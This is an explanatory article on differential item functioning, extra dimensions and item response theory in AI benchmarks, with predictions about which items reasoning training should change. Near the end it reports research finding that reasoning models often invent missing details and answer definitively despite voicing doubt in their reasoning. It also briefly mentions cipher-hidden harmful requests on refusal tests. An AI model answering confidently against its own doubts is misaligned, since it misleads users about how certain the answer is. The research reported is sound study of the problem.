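# Telling differential item functioning from a new dimension across generations of AI models

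## Items, latent traits and groups of models

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test takers from different groups succeed on it at different rates even though they have the same level of the trait the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, where it is used to check school and admissions tests for fairness. Researchers have begun to apply it to tests of AI models, mostly language models. An item on these tests is one scored question, task or prompt, such as a multiple-choice question about chemistry or a request for help with a crime, which the model should refuse.

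Suppose an evaluator adds 60 new items to a battery of 500. Most models do about as well on the new items as their old scores predict. But reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering, get 70% of them right when their old scores predict 50%. The new items may work differently for reasoning models, because the answer format suits them or because their training data contained near-copies of the items. Or the new items may measure something that the old battery barely touched and that reasoning models are better at, such as keeping track of a long plan. Counting the new items in the published score overstates reasoning models' ability if the first explanation is right, while dropping them hides a real difference in ability if the second is right.

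### The response matrix and the two-parameter model

Every AI evaluation produces a table with one row per model and one column per item. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo last updated in June 2026, calls this table the response matrix. A cell holds 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if it did not. It can also hold a fraction, such as the share of repeated attempts that succeeded, and it is empty if nobody ran that model on that item. In a test of refusals, the columns are harmful requests, and a 1 means that the model behaved safely, usually by refusing.

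The empty cells make it harder to compare old and new models of equal ability on added items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, the textbook's chapter on evaluation data, uses the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that takes new problems from ongoing contests. Its matrix has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are full, because the older models were tested only on the 713 or 880 problems in earlier versions. The newer models also tend to be stronger, so the added problems have few results from weak, old models.

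Percentage correct mixes up the model and the items: 60% may come from a strong model on hard items or a weak model on easy ones. Item response theory, the main branch of modern psychometrics, pulls the two apart with a formula for each cell of the matrix. The two-parameter logistic model is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's level on a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that affects its answers to several items. On a mathematics test θ is mathematical ability, and on a refusal test it is the tendency to refuse. An item's difficulty b is measured on the same scale as θ, and a model whose θ equals b succeeds on the item half the time. The discrimination a, also called the loading, is how strongly success on the item depends on θ. Analysts usually set the average θ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

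If an item has b = 0 and a = 1.5, a model at θ = 1 succeeds with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) = 1/1.22, or 82%, and a model at θ = −1 succeeds 18% of the time. If a is 0.5 instead, the probabilities are 62% and 38%, so the item does little to distinguish the two models. For multiple-choice items, analysts often add a third parameter, a minimum success probability that accounts for lucky guesses and would be about 0.25 with four options.

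In human testing, psychometricians can only infer the P in this formula, because they can't give a student the same question a hundred times and have the student forget it in between. An evaluator can do this with an AI model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, the chapter on these formulas, describes giving a model the same item repeatedly with no memory between attempts, keeping the random sampling of answers switched on, and counting the successes. After 100 attempts at an item with P = 0.5, the standard error is five percentage points.

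Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the textbook's last chapter, reports that the two-parameter model fits AI benchmark data well, as does the simpler Rasch model, in which every item has the same a. But this finding concerns whole benchmarks. A battery of 500 items can fit well on average while 20 added items fit badly for one group of models.

### Impact, and the two forms of DIF

A DIF analysis compares a focal group, here the reasoning models, with a reference group that serves as the baseline. An item has DIF if, at some level of θ, the two groups have different probabilities of success. Because the definition compares models with the same θ, the groups can differ greatly in their scores without any item having DIF.

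In a hypothetical example, ten reasoning models and ten others answer three items, each with a = 1. Eight of the reasoning models have θ = 1 and two have θ = 0. Of the others, two have θ = 1 and eight have θ = 0.

| Item difficulty b | Any model at θ = 0 | Any model at θ = 1 | Average, reasoning models | Average, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 88% | 85% | 76% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 68% | 55% |
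| 1 | 27% | 50% | 45% | 32% |

The reasoning models lead on every item, by 9 to 14 points, and no item has DIF. A reasoning model at θ = 1 does no better than any other model at θ = 1, but more of the reasoning models have a θ that high. Psychometricians call this kind of real difference in the trait "impact", though they have used the word in different ways. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2017) recount in *Is Difference in Measurement Outcome between Groups Differential Responding, Bias or Disparity?* that Holland and Thayer used it in 1988 for the raw gap in success rates, whatever the cause, while Ackerman in 1992 kept it for a gap produced by a difference in a valid skill. Ackerman's narrower usage is more useful here because the evaluator is trying to explain the raw gap.

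The raw gap between groups on an item is a poor guide to DIF. *Differential Item Functioning*, a statistics tutorial by Briggs, analyses a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. The male students led by 7.6 percentage points on item 8, and the female students led by 3.1 on item 12. When Briggs compared students with similar total scores, the difference on item 8 was negligible by the usual rule of thumb, but the smaller gap on item 12 was moderate DIF. The male students got slightly more items right overall, so a lead for them on any one item is partly expected, while a lead for the female students is more surprising.

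DIF is uniform if one group has the same advantage in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success) at all levels of ability. In the formula, the two groups then have the same a but different b. Briggs draws such a case with a = 1.2 for both groups, b = 0 for the reference group and b = 0.8 for the focal group. At θ = 0 the reference group succeeds 50% of the time and the focal group 28%. At θ = 1 they succeed 77% and 56% of the time, and at θ = 3, 97% and 93%. The gap in log-odds is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 at every θ, but the gap in percentage points narrows at high θ because both groups approach 100%.

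Non-uniform DIF means that the advantage changes with ability, because the groups differ in a. With b = 0 for both groups, a = 1.5 for the reference group and a = 0.6 for the focal group, the reference group leads by 82% to 65% at θ = 1 and trails by 18% to 35% at θ = −1. The difference vanishes when averaged over models spread evenly around zero, which is one reason most statistics that detect DIF are better at finding the uniform kind. Briggs describes non-uniform DIF as a case where the two curves cross, which is true of the formula, but the crossing point may lie below every model in the sample, and then one group leads throughout by a varying margin. *Analysis of Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule*, a study of a clinical assessment, avoids this problem by defining a difference in b as uniform DIF and a difference in a as non-uniform DIF.

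### From test fairness to groups of models

DIF analysis grew out of worries about unfair tests. According to Wu and colleagues, studies of test bias began in the 1960s, and early ones often checked whether a test predicted an outside outcome equally well for different groups. By the 1980s researchers had turned to single items. *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing* records that they looked first at African Americans and later at women, language minorities, immigrants and people with disabilities. The work was called "item bias" research until people noticed that many of the flagged items weren't biased, and in 1993 Holland and Wainer argued for the neutral term "differential item functioning". For AI batteries, the most important reason to keep the term neutral comes from Briggs, who points out that a flagged item may measure a second dimension that belongs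 in the test.

Groups of AI models differ in kind from groups of students. Wu and colleagues distinguish groups that share a demographic trait, groups that people join by choice, and groups that researchers form, as in an experiment. Reasoning models are closest to an experimental group, because developers applied the reasoning training to them. What counts as a test taker is also partly a matter of definition. On multi-step tasks, Stanford AIMS Lab counts a row of the matrix as a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and handles its errors. One set of trained weights can therefore appear in both groups, once with tools and once without, unlike a student in a comparison of male and female test takers.

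Groups of models also differ in many ways at once. Reasoning models tend to be newer than the models that evaluators compare them with, and they may come from different companies. Wu and colleagues raise the same problem in human studies, where a gap between two groups may come from something like motivation. They argue that researchers must balance such background differences before attributing the gap to group membership. The literature on DIF in AI is still young. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies the method with human learners as one group and language models as the other, to find exam questions that are open to AI misuse. Stanford AIMS Lab lists DIF across model families among the field's open problems.

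### Invariance, local independence and extra dimensions

If no item has DIF, the test has measurement invariance. Every item then has the same parameters in every group, so models with the same θ have the same chance of success on a given item, whichever group they belong to. *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing* (Cole and Lacey, 2023) treats DIF as a failure of measurement invariance.

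Checking for DIF takes more than fitting the formula to each group and comparing the values of b, because the zero point of θ is arbitrary. Briggs gives the example of two groups whose true averages are 0 and 0.5. An analyst who fits them separately, setting each group's average to zero, will find every item 0.5 units harder for the weaker group. This looks like DIF on the whole test, but it is only impact. Analysts usually pick anchor items, which they assume work the same way in all groups, and use them to put both groups on one scale. If every item on the test disadvantages the same group, however, the test data alone cannot reveal it.

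Giving each model a single θ, as we have so far, also assumes local independence, which means that among models with the same θ, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. Suppose that models at some θ solve one coding task 60% of the time and a second task 50% of the time. Under local independence, they should solve both 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. If they solve both 45% of the time, the two tasks share something that θ does not cover, which leaves a residual correlation between them. The cause can be trivial, such as a shared reading passage or prompt template, both of which Stanford AIMS Lab mentions.

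It can also be a second trait. A test has more than one dimension if no single θ per model is enough to make the answers locally independent, but two or more are. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe item response models as latent factor models, meaning models that explain many observed answers by a few hidden quantities, and there is no need to stop at one. With two traits the formula becomes

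P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Each trait has its own loading, and d sets how easy the item is overall. With a single trait, d equals −ab and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Each further trait adds a term to the sum, so a high θ₂ can make up for a low θ₁. This is a substantive assumption, and it is doubtful for a task that needs both skills at once.

Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes two reasons why one θ may fail. One is bad items, such as those with a wrong answer key or answers that leaked into training data. Removing them may repair the scale. The other is that models can have different strengths. A model that is strong at mathematics and weak at coding will break a single scale even if every item is sound. In that case, the analyst should narrow the claim or add a dimension. The lab also warns that an analyst can almost always make the data fit one scale by deleting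 enough items, even if the data are noise.

Suppose that, for the evaluator with the 60 added items, θ₁ is the general ability behind the old battery and θ₂ is skill at long plans. Suppose also that the old items all have a₂ = 0, so success on them does not depend on planning. An added item has a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.8 and d = −1. Two models both have θ₁ = 1. One has θ₂ = 0 and solves the item 50% of the time. The other, a reasoning model, has θ₂ = 1.5 and solves it 77% of the time. An evaluator who matches models on the old battery will treat these two as equals and will see the same gap on the added item that DIF would produce.

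## How an extra dimension produces the pattern of differential item functioning

The added item that favoured the better planner had the same parameters for both models. Around 1990, psychometricians worked out when such items produce DIF between whole groups. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, credit this work to Kok in 1988, Ackerman and Camilli in 1992, and Shealy and Stout in 1993. All of them describe items that are meant to measure one skill but also measure another.

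Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, call the intended trait the target ability, θ, and the unintended one a nuisance determinant, η (eta). One of their examples is a mathematics test whose word problems require sophisticated written English, which puts people with English as a second language at a disadvantage. There is potential for bias if, among people with the same θ, one group tends to have less η. This potential has no effect on a test of pure arithmetic, but when some items depend on η, people with the same θ succeed on those items at different rates depending on their group, and the bias is "expressed". Because the scoring adds up the items, several biases too small to detect individually can become a large bias in the total.

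### When the groups differ at equal ability

In this notation, the log-odds of success on an added item are

a₁θ + a₂η − d

This is the earlier two-trait formula with θ and η in place of θ₁ and θ₂. The only other change is that d now has a minus sign, so a higher d means a harder item. The values of a₁, a₂ and d are the same for every model, so an evaluator who could match models on both θ and η would find no DIF.

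Suppose the evaluator can match on θ only. Let μ be a group's average θ and κ (kappa) its average η, with the subscript F for the focal group, the reasoning models, and R for the reference group. Models with more general ability usually plan better too, so within each group η tends to rise with θ. Call the slope β (beta), the average rise in η for each unit of θ, and assume that it is the same in both groups. At a given θ, the average η is then

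- κF + β(θ − μF) among reasoning models
- κR + β(θ − μR) among the others

Putting each into the log-odds and subtracting removes a₁θ, βθ and d, which both groups share. What remains is

difference at equal θ ≈ a₂ × [(κF − κR) − β(μF − μR)]

The bracket is the focal group's lead in η minus the lead its higher θ predicts. If a₂ is 0, the item doesn't depend on η, so there is no DIF however the groups differ. If a₂ is not 0, the extra dimension causes DIF only when the difference in η between the groups is larger or smaller than their difference in θ predicts.

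For example, suppose a₂ = 0.8, β = 0.6, and the reasoning models' average θ is 1 higher than the other models', so their η is expected to be 0.6 higher. The last column gives the reasoning models' success rate at the θ where other models succeed half the time.

| Actual lead in η | Lead beyond what θ predicts | DIF in log-odds | Success of reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 67% |
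| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.32 | 42% |
| 0 | −0.6 | −0.48 | 38% |

The item needs planning, and the reasoning models are better planners on average whether their lead is 0.6 or 0.2. Yet the item shows no DIF when the lead is 0.6, and it appears to be biased against them when the lead is 0.2.

In the bottom row, DIF appears even though the groups are equally good at planning, because matching on θ pairs a typical reasoning model with a conventional model that is unusually strong for its group. That conventional model probably also plans unusually well for its group. Ackerman and Ma overlook this case when they write that DIF requires a "perfect storm", in which items measure an unintended skill and the groups differ in their distributions of that skill. Their equation is more accurate than their summary, because it compares the distributions of the second skill at a fixed level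 of the first. Shealy (1989) had already stated the condition in that form in *An item response theory-based statistical procedure for detecting concurrent internal bias*.

The formula is approximate for two reasons. First, if the slopes differ between groups, a term a₂(βF − βR)θ remains after the subtraction, and the DIF is non-uniform. Second, the percentages in the table were calculated as if every model at a given θ had its group's average η. Real models vary around that average, which pulls success rates towards 50%. With a₂ = 1 and average log-odds of 2, a group with no spread in η succeeds 88% of the time, and a group with a standard deviation of 1 succeeds 84% of the time. Two groups with equal averages but unequal spread will therefore show a little DIF. Shealy and Stout exclude such cases by considering only distributions of η that do not cross.

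Most simulation studies create DIF by giving the two groups different item parameters, without saying why the parameters would differ. Ackerman and Ma keep the parameters fixed and change only the distributions of the two abilities. They use formulas from Camilli's 1992 paper to predict the discrimination and difficulty estimates from fitting a one-trait model to two-trait data. On a hypothetical 19-item test, the estimates for the same items change with the group's ability distribution. An analyst who saw only the estimates would conclude that the items worked differently in the two groups.

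The one-trait scale in such an analysis is a blend of the two abilities, weighted by what the items measure. If the evaluator who adds 60 planning items to a battery of 500 matches models on the old 500, the added items favour reasoning models. Matching on all 560 brings some planning skill into the matching score. A reasoning model will then tend to have slightly less general ability than the conventional model it is matched with, so the old items will appear slightly biased against it.

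On tests of disposition, a₂ can be negative. Suppose θ is the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and some added items hide the request in a cipher. A model that cannot decode the cipher produces a useless reply, which a grader may score as safe. If η is decoding skill, better decoders look less safe than other models with the same tendency to refuse. Shealy and Stout assume that more η never lowers the chance of success, so their theorem does not cover this item, but the formula above does. Other items might describe a task whose danger becomes clear only after some thought, so models that think longer would look safer on them. A battery with both kinds of item could show no difference in the total score even though many of its items have DIF. Shealy and Stout (1993), in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences*, call this cancellation,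 and call the build-up of small biases in one direction amplification.

### Two explanations with the same success rates

The theory so far shows that an extra dimension can produce DIF. The evaluator has to infer the cause from the DIF instead, and success rates on single items don't help with that.

An item with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 0 has log-odds of success θ + η. Suppose η is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups and unrelated to θ within each group, with a mean of 0 among conventional models and 1 among reasoning models. At θ = 0, conventional models succeed 50% of the time. A reasoning model with η = 1 would succeed 73% of the time, but averaging over the spread in η lowers the group's rate to 70%.

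A second item depends on θ alone, with a loading of 0.85. Its difficulty is 0 for conventional models and −1 for reasoning models, perhaps because the answer format suits them. At θ = 0 the success rates are again 50% and 70%. For any θ between −2 and 2, each group's success rates on the two items differ by less than half a percentage point. A statistic that compares the groups' success rates on one item at a time cannot distinguish the two explanations, however many models the evaluator tests.

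The evaluator can see the difference by looking at two such items together. Under the item shift, all conventional models at θ = 0 have the same 50% chance on each item, so local independence holds. Under the extra dimension, a conventional model with η = 1 has a 73% chance on each item and one with η = −1 has a 27% chance on each, which leaves a residual correlation between the items.

| Among models at θ = 0 | Item shift | Extra dimension |
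|---|---|---|
| Conventional models solve a given item | 50% | 50% |
| Reasoning models solve a given item | 70% | 70% |
| Conventional models solve both items | 25% | 29% |
| Reasoning models solve both items | 49% | 52% |
| Correlation among conventional models | 0 | .17 |
| Correlation among reasoning models | 0 | .16 |

The figure of .17 is the covariance between the two items divided by the variance of each. The chance of success has a variance of 0.043 among conventional models, and because both items share that chance, 0.043 is also their covariance. A right-or-wrong outcome with a 50% success rate has a variance of 0.25, and 0.043/0.25 = .17.

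An extra dimension thus shows up as variation that several items share among models of equal θ in the same group. The gap between the groups is the same under both explanations. The evaluator has to compute the correlation within each group, because pooling the groups creates a correlation even without an extra dimension. With equal numbers of conventional and reasoning models, the item shift alone gives a pooled correlation of about .04, since reasoning models do better on both items.

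With 60 models in a group, the standard error of one correlation is about .13, so a correlation of .17 in a single pair of items cannot distinguish the two explanations. But 12 added items make 66 pairs. If the items were unrelated at fixed θ, the average of the 66 correlations would have a standard error of about .13/√66 = .016, and an average of .17 would be roughly ten standard errors from zero. The correlations also widen the spread in the number of added items that each model solves. Conventional models at θ = 0 solve 6 of the 12 on average under either explanation, but the standard deviation is 1.7 under the item shift and 3.0 under the extra dimension.

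Repeated attempts also help distinguish the two cases. The correlation of .17 applies when each model tries each item once, so most of the variation is luck. If every model makes 100 independent attempts at each item and the evaluator correlates the success rates, the extra dimension gives a correlation of about .95 and the item shift still gives 0. With real models, the extra dimension would give a correlation below .95, because each model will have quirks specific to individual items.

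These calculations are also optimistic about the rest of the data, because they take θ as known exactly. If the estimates of θ are rough, models with equal estimates will differ in their true θ, and all the items that depend on θ will correlate with one another among those models. Sixty models also provide less information if twenty of them are fine-tuned copies of one base model than if all sixty are unrelated. With real data, an evaluator would fit both explanations to the whole response matrix and allow for these problems.

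The shared variation may be present in only one group. Ackerman and Ma describe a mathematics test with story problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. Some fourth graders cannot read that well, so the fourth graders' results reflect both reading and mathematics. If all the fifth graders read well enough, their results on the same test will differ only because of mathematics. The same could happen with planning items if conventional models vary widely in η but nearly all reasoning models have enough of it that the items reveal no differences among them. An evaluator who checked only the reasoning models would then miss the second dimension.

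### When no response matrix can separate them

Suppose that η is constant within each group, at 0 for conventional models and 1 for reasoning models. The log-odds of success are then a₁θ − d for conventional models and a₁θ + a₂ − d for reasoning models. This is also the formula for an item that depends on θ alone and is easier for reasoning models by a₂. With twelve items, each item can have its own a₂, so the values of a₂ can match any set of twelve shifts. Every possible response matrix therefore has the same probability under both explanations, and data from more models, items or attempts would not help to distinguish them.

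A group of models with the same calculator comes close to this case. Every model in the group has access to exact arithmetic and no model in the other group does, so a response matrix can show that arithmetic items are easier with the calculator, but not whether "access to exact arithmetic" is a trait or a set of item shifts. In less extreme cases, the two are still hard to tell apart in practice. If the standard deviation of η inside each group is 0.5 instead of 1, the correlation among conventional models in the worked example falls from .17 to .06, while the gap between the groups hardly changes.

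The two explanations also coincide if η varies inside each group but depends only on θ there, because models in a group with the same θ then have the same η. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) gives an invented example with this structure. Pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school take three arithmetic items. Item 1 is 365 − 277, item 2 tests the order of operations, and item 3 involves fractions. Inside each group, all three items fit the Rasch model. The difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of item 1 relative to them changes.

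An analyst could say that item 1 has DIF, because items 2 and 3 agree with each other and form the majority. A curriculum expert could say that items 2 and 3 have DIF, because item 1 is the only one that both groups should find easy and so the only fair comparison. The two analyses have exactly the same likelihood but lead to very different conclusions about the pupils. With the same pass mark, half of the secondary pupils pass if items 2 and 3 are the anchor, and about 10% pass if item 1 is the anchor.

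Bechger and colleagues suggest that the two sets of items measure different abilities, and that the relation between those abilities differs between groups. That may be right, but the data cannot confirm it. One scale fits all three items within each group, so the two abilities would have to rise and fall together perfectly within a group. The only evidence for two abilities is the shift in difficulty that the second is supposed to explain.

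A similar ambiguity appears in their real data, which compare 424 twelve-year-olds who took 15 intelligence test items on a computer with 572 who took them on paper. The items looked the same in both formats, and the Rasch model fitted each group. Still, the items' relative difficulties differed significantly between the groups, and the items appeared to fall into three main clusters. The clusters could reflect three abilities, or the shifts in difficulty could come from how the items were presented. The good fit within each group does not support the three-ability explanation.

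### Whether all DIF comes from an extra dimension

Some psychometricians have held that DIF is always caused by a trait that the analyst has left out. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, attribute the equation of item bias with multidimensionality to Kok, and quote a similar statement about whole tests by Shealy and Stout. The view is attractive because it can explain many shifts with one cause. For example, an unexpected lead in planning can account for the shifts on a dozen items. If it does, the shifts should be largest on the items that depend most on planning. Roussos and Stout (1996), in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*, build a procedure on this idea, in which analysts test bundles of items that measure similar dimensions and can find that a prediction they made about a bundle beforehand was wrong.

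In the Purdue University dissertation *Does DIF signal a lack of essential unidimensionality?*, Ningying Wu objects that researchers often attribute DIF to an additional dimension without demonstrating that one exists. They have found only that group membership affected the measurement, which many rival hypotheses might explain.

Borsboom and colleagues give an example of DIF without an extra dimension. A psychologist who has no ruler measures height by questionnaire, and one item is "I would do well on a basketball team". Women agree with it more often than men of the same height, because people compare themselves with their own sex, and 5.8 feet is tall for a woman but short for a man. The item has DIF even though height is the only trait involved, and men and women who are equally tall for their sex answer alike. The same could happen with AI models if a questionnaire asked whether they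 were more cautious than "similar systems" and reasoning models took that to mean other reasoning models.

Ackerman and Ma add that DIF can arise even when two groups have identical distributions of both abilities, if the groups solve the problem in different ways. Suppose that reasoning models work an item out, so their log-odds of success are θ, while conventional models recall the answer, so theirs are η. Let both traits average 0 in both groups and be unrelated. At θ = 1, the reasoning models succeed 73% of the time and the conventional models 50%. At θ = −1, the figures are 27% and 50%. The groups differ because the item's loadings on the two traits are not the same in both, so this is DIF even for an analyst who models both traits.

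A defender of the universal view can explain the basketball example by treating the average height of one's own sex as a second trait. This trait has one value for all men and another for all women, like η in the limit case. The defender can explain any DIF the same way, by defining a trait that is 1 in one group and 0 in the other and giving each item whatever loading it needs. Defended this way, the universal view fits every possible result, so it is true by definition and gives no information about the models.

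The claim that an extra dimension explains all DIF becomes testable if a trait counts as a dimension only when it affects several items and varies among equally able models in at least one group. The claim is then false. Suppose the answer to one added item leaked into the training data of every reasoning model in the sample. That item would be easier for those models at equal θ, but it would correlate with no other item inside the group. The narrower claim that an extra dimension explains the DIF on a particular set of added items can be true or false, and an evaluator can test it by looking for the correlations it predicts.

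### Auxiliary and nuisance dimensions

Those correlations would not show that the items measure something worth measuring. Suppose near-copies of all 12 added items leaked, and only some reasoning models trained on them. Those models would do better on the whole set than equally able models that had not seen the copies. Exposure to the leak would be a second dimension by every statistical test, and it would produce the same correlations within the group as skill at planning would.

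Psychometricians distinguish an auxiliary dimension, which the test is meant to measure alongside its main trait, from a nuisance dimension, which the test is not meant to measure. The same equations describe both, so the classification depends on the purpose of the test. Planning skill is auxiliary in a battery meant to measure how well models carry out long projects, but it is a nuisance in a test of chemistry knowledge whose questions happen to need many steps. Exposure to leaked items is a nuisance in any test of ability.

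Decoding skill on a refusal test could be a nuisance or part of what the test should measure. If the battery is meant to measure a model's disposition to help with a crime, the ability to read a cipher is a nuisance. If it is meant to predict how often attackers who use ciphers will get harmful help, decoding skill belongs in the test, because a model that cannot decode the request is safer against them. The purpose of the test therefore affects how the evaluator should score the items, even when everyone agrees on the loadings.

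The statistics require this kind of decision from the start. Shealy and Stout's procedure needs a "valid subtest", a set of anchor items that depend only on the target ability. They call whether such a subtest exists, and how to identify it, a problem of construct validity, meaning what a test really measures. In their view, the choice must rest mainly on expert opinion, or on data at least partly from outside the test.

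Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, finds that only a handful of AI benchmarks define what they measure as clearly as tests in the social sciences do. Benchmark developers tend to collect very many questions and assume that together they represent the skill. But a skill such as mathematical reasoning applies in endlessly many situations, so even a huge collection can leave out important parts of it. If the old battery's only definition of general ability is its list of 500 questions, there is no fact about whether planning was part of the target. Its maintainers have to decide that before they can call the new dimension auxiliary or a nuisance.

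## Which items reasoning training, tools and distillation should change

An evaluator who looks for a common feature among the flagged items only after seeing the results will almost always find one. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a DIF test flags about three of 60 added items even when none has DIF, and almost any three items share some feature. Predictions written down beforehand are less likely to come true by chance. Suppose the evaluator names ten items that should favour reasoning models. If none of them has DIF, each estimate is about equally likely to favour either group, so the chance that all ten favour reasoning models is about 1 in 1,000.

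The predictions have to be about success at equal θ, not improvement. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) ran 11 models at several levels of reasoning effort on 820 problems and estimated θ for each model at each level. Going from low to medium effort raised θ by an average of 0.31 on logic problems and 0.17 on problems about following constraints. On a battery that weighted the two equally, overall θ would rise by 0.24. Compared with other models at the same overall θ, a model at medium effort would then look 0.07 better at logic and 0.07 worse at following constraints, even though it had improved at both. An item that reasoning helps only a little can therefore show DIF against reasoning models.

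### Multi-step calculation

A model that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation internally, with a fixed amount of computation per word. A reasoning model can work out one step, write it down and use it in the next.

Before reasoning models became common, users got some of this effect by asking a model to think step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons of results with and without it from 110 papers. The prompting raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. In the paper's own tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

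Most of the benefit came from carrying out calculations, and less from planning them. Sprague and colleagues also found no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require using several facts in sequence, so an item doesn't qualify just because it has several parts. The evaluator should list the items where a model has to compute a result, keep it and use it in a later calculation.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in current models. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. They ran 18 models without tools, at low effort and at each model's highest effort. For each family, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 attempts right, with four attempts per version.

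| Item type | Families | Average gain from more reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Following strict constraints | 13 | 28.5 |
| Manipulating symbols by rule | 8 | 26.2 |
| Reordering or editing strings | 6 | 26.0 |
| Spatial reasoning | 17 | 13.1 |
| Reading text in images | 11 | 5.7 |
| Identifying colours | 10 | 4.9 |
| Counting objects in images | 12 | 1.9 |

The gains are large partly because the standard is strict. If attempts were independent, raising single-attempt accuracy from 95% to 99% would increase the chance of answering correctly on all 16 attempts from 44% to 85%. The ranking of item types by gain is therefore more informative than the size of the gains.

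The table also shows why a category label is a poor basis for a prediction. Constraint items are at the top of the table, yet they gained least when Patel and colleagues went from low to medium effort. The two benchmarks use different units, but they also put different items under the label. Kelly and colleagues' constraint items require a model to suppress what it would naturally write, and reasoning gives it a chance to catch its mistakes. *GIM* tends to classify hard problems that mix constraints with logic or arithmetic as logic or arithmetic, which leaves the easier ones under "constraints".

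### Facts and pictures

Newer experiments contradict the view that thinking often helps little or not at all on simple factual questions, and may even hurt. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) sums up this view, which seems to follow from the idea that reasoning helps with calculation.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, using factual questions that mostly needed a single fact. All three did better with reasoning on, and they improved no more on complex questions than on simple ones. The researchers then replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever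 the text contains. Most of the rest seems to come from related facts that the model writes down before answering.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts that a model has stored from facts it can recall. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the original passage up to where the fact appears. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking helped most with rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones.

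The evaluator should therefore split the recall items by how rare the fact is and by answer format. Free-answer items about rare facts should get easier with reasoning, while items about famous facts should change less because models already recall them. Multiple-choice versions should probably change less too, since the options give the model a cue. That may be one reason Sprague and colleagues, who used mostly multiple-choice and short-answer questions, saw so little effect on knowledge items.

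The simple prediction does better on visual items. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on Kelly and colleagues' mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on the visual ones. This is probably because the error happens when the model takes in the image. If it has merged two overlapping keys on a ring into one, more reasoning won't correct the count.

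This holds on average, with exceptions in both directions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.9% to 55.7% on the visual families, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. With only 51 visual families, each figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so part of this spread is noise.

Some visual items are too hard to reveal DIF. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models at their highest effort on 85 visual problems in July 2026. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine, while people averaged 96.1%. When both groups score close to zero on an item, it can't show a difference between them, even if they differ in the skill it needs.

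### Questions that reasoning makes harder

Reasoning training can also lower success. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added up to five irrelevant numerical statements. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without reasoning, but was right only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. That drop didn't appear when the researchers set the reasoning budget, so some of it may occur just because confused attempts run longer.

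OpenAI's o3 was steadier on these items, and it improved with more reasoning when the distractors were snippets of Python code. An evaluator who adds such items should expect the direction of change to differ among reasoning models.

The prediction is clearer for unanswerable questions. A model succeeds on them by abstaining, for example by pointing out that a medical question leaves out the patient's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that reasoning training cut abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed doubt in their reasoning. Checkpoints from another model's training showed that the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers also lowered abstention.

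Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same weakness across six pairs of reasoning and ordinary models. They then trained several small reasoning models with a reward for working out whether a question contains enough information and stopping there. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the chains of reasoning became 44% shorter. The prediction should therefore name the training recipe, because "reasoning models abstain less" may be true of models rewarded only for correct answers but false of those rewarded for abstaining.

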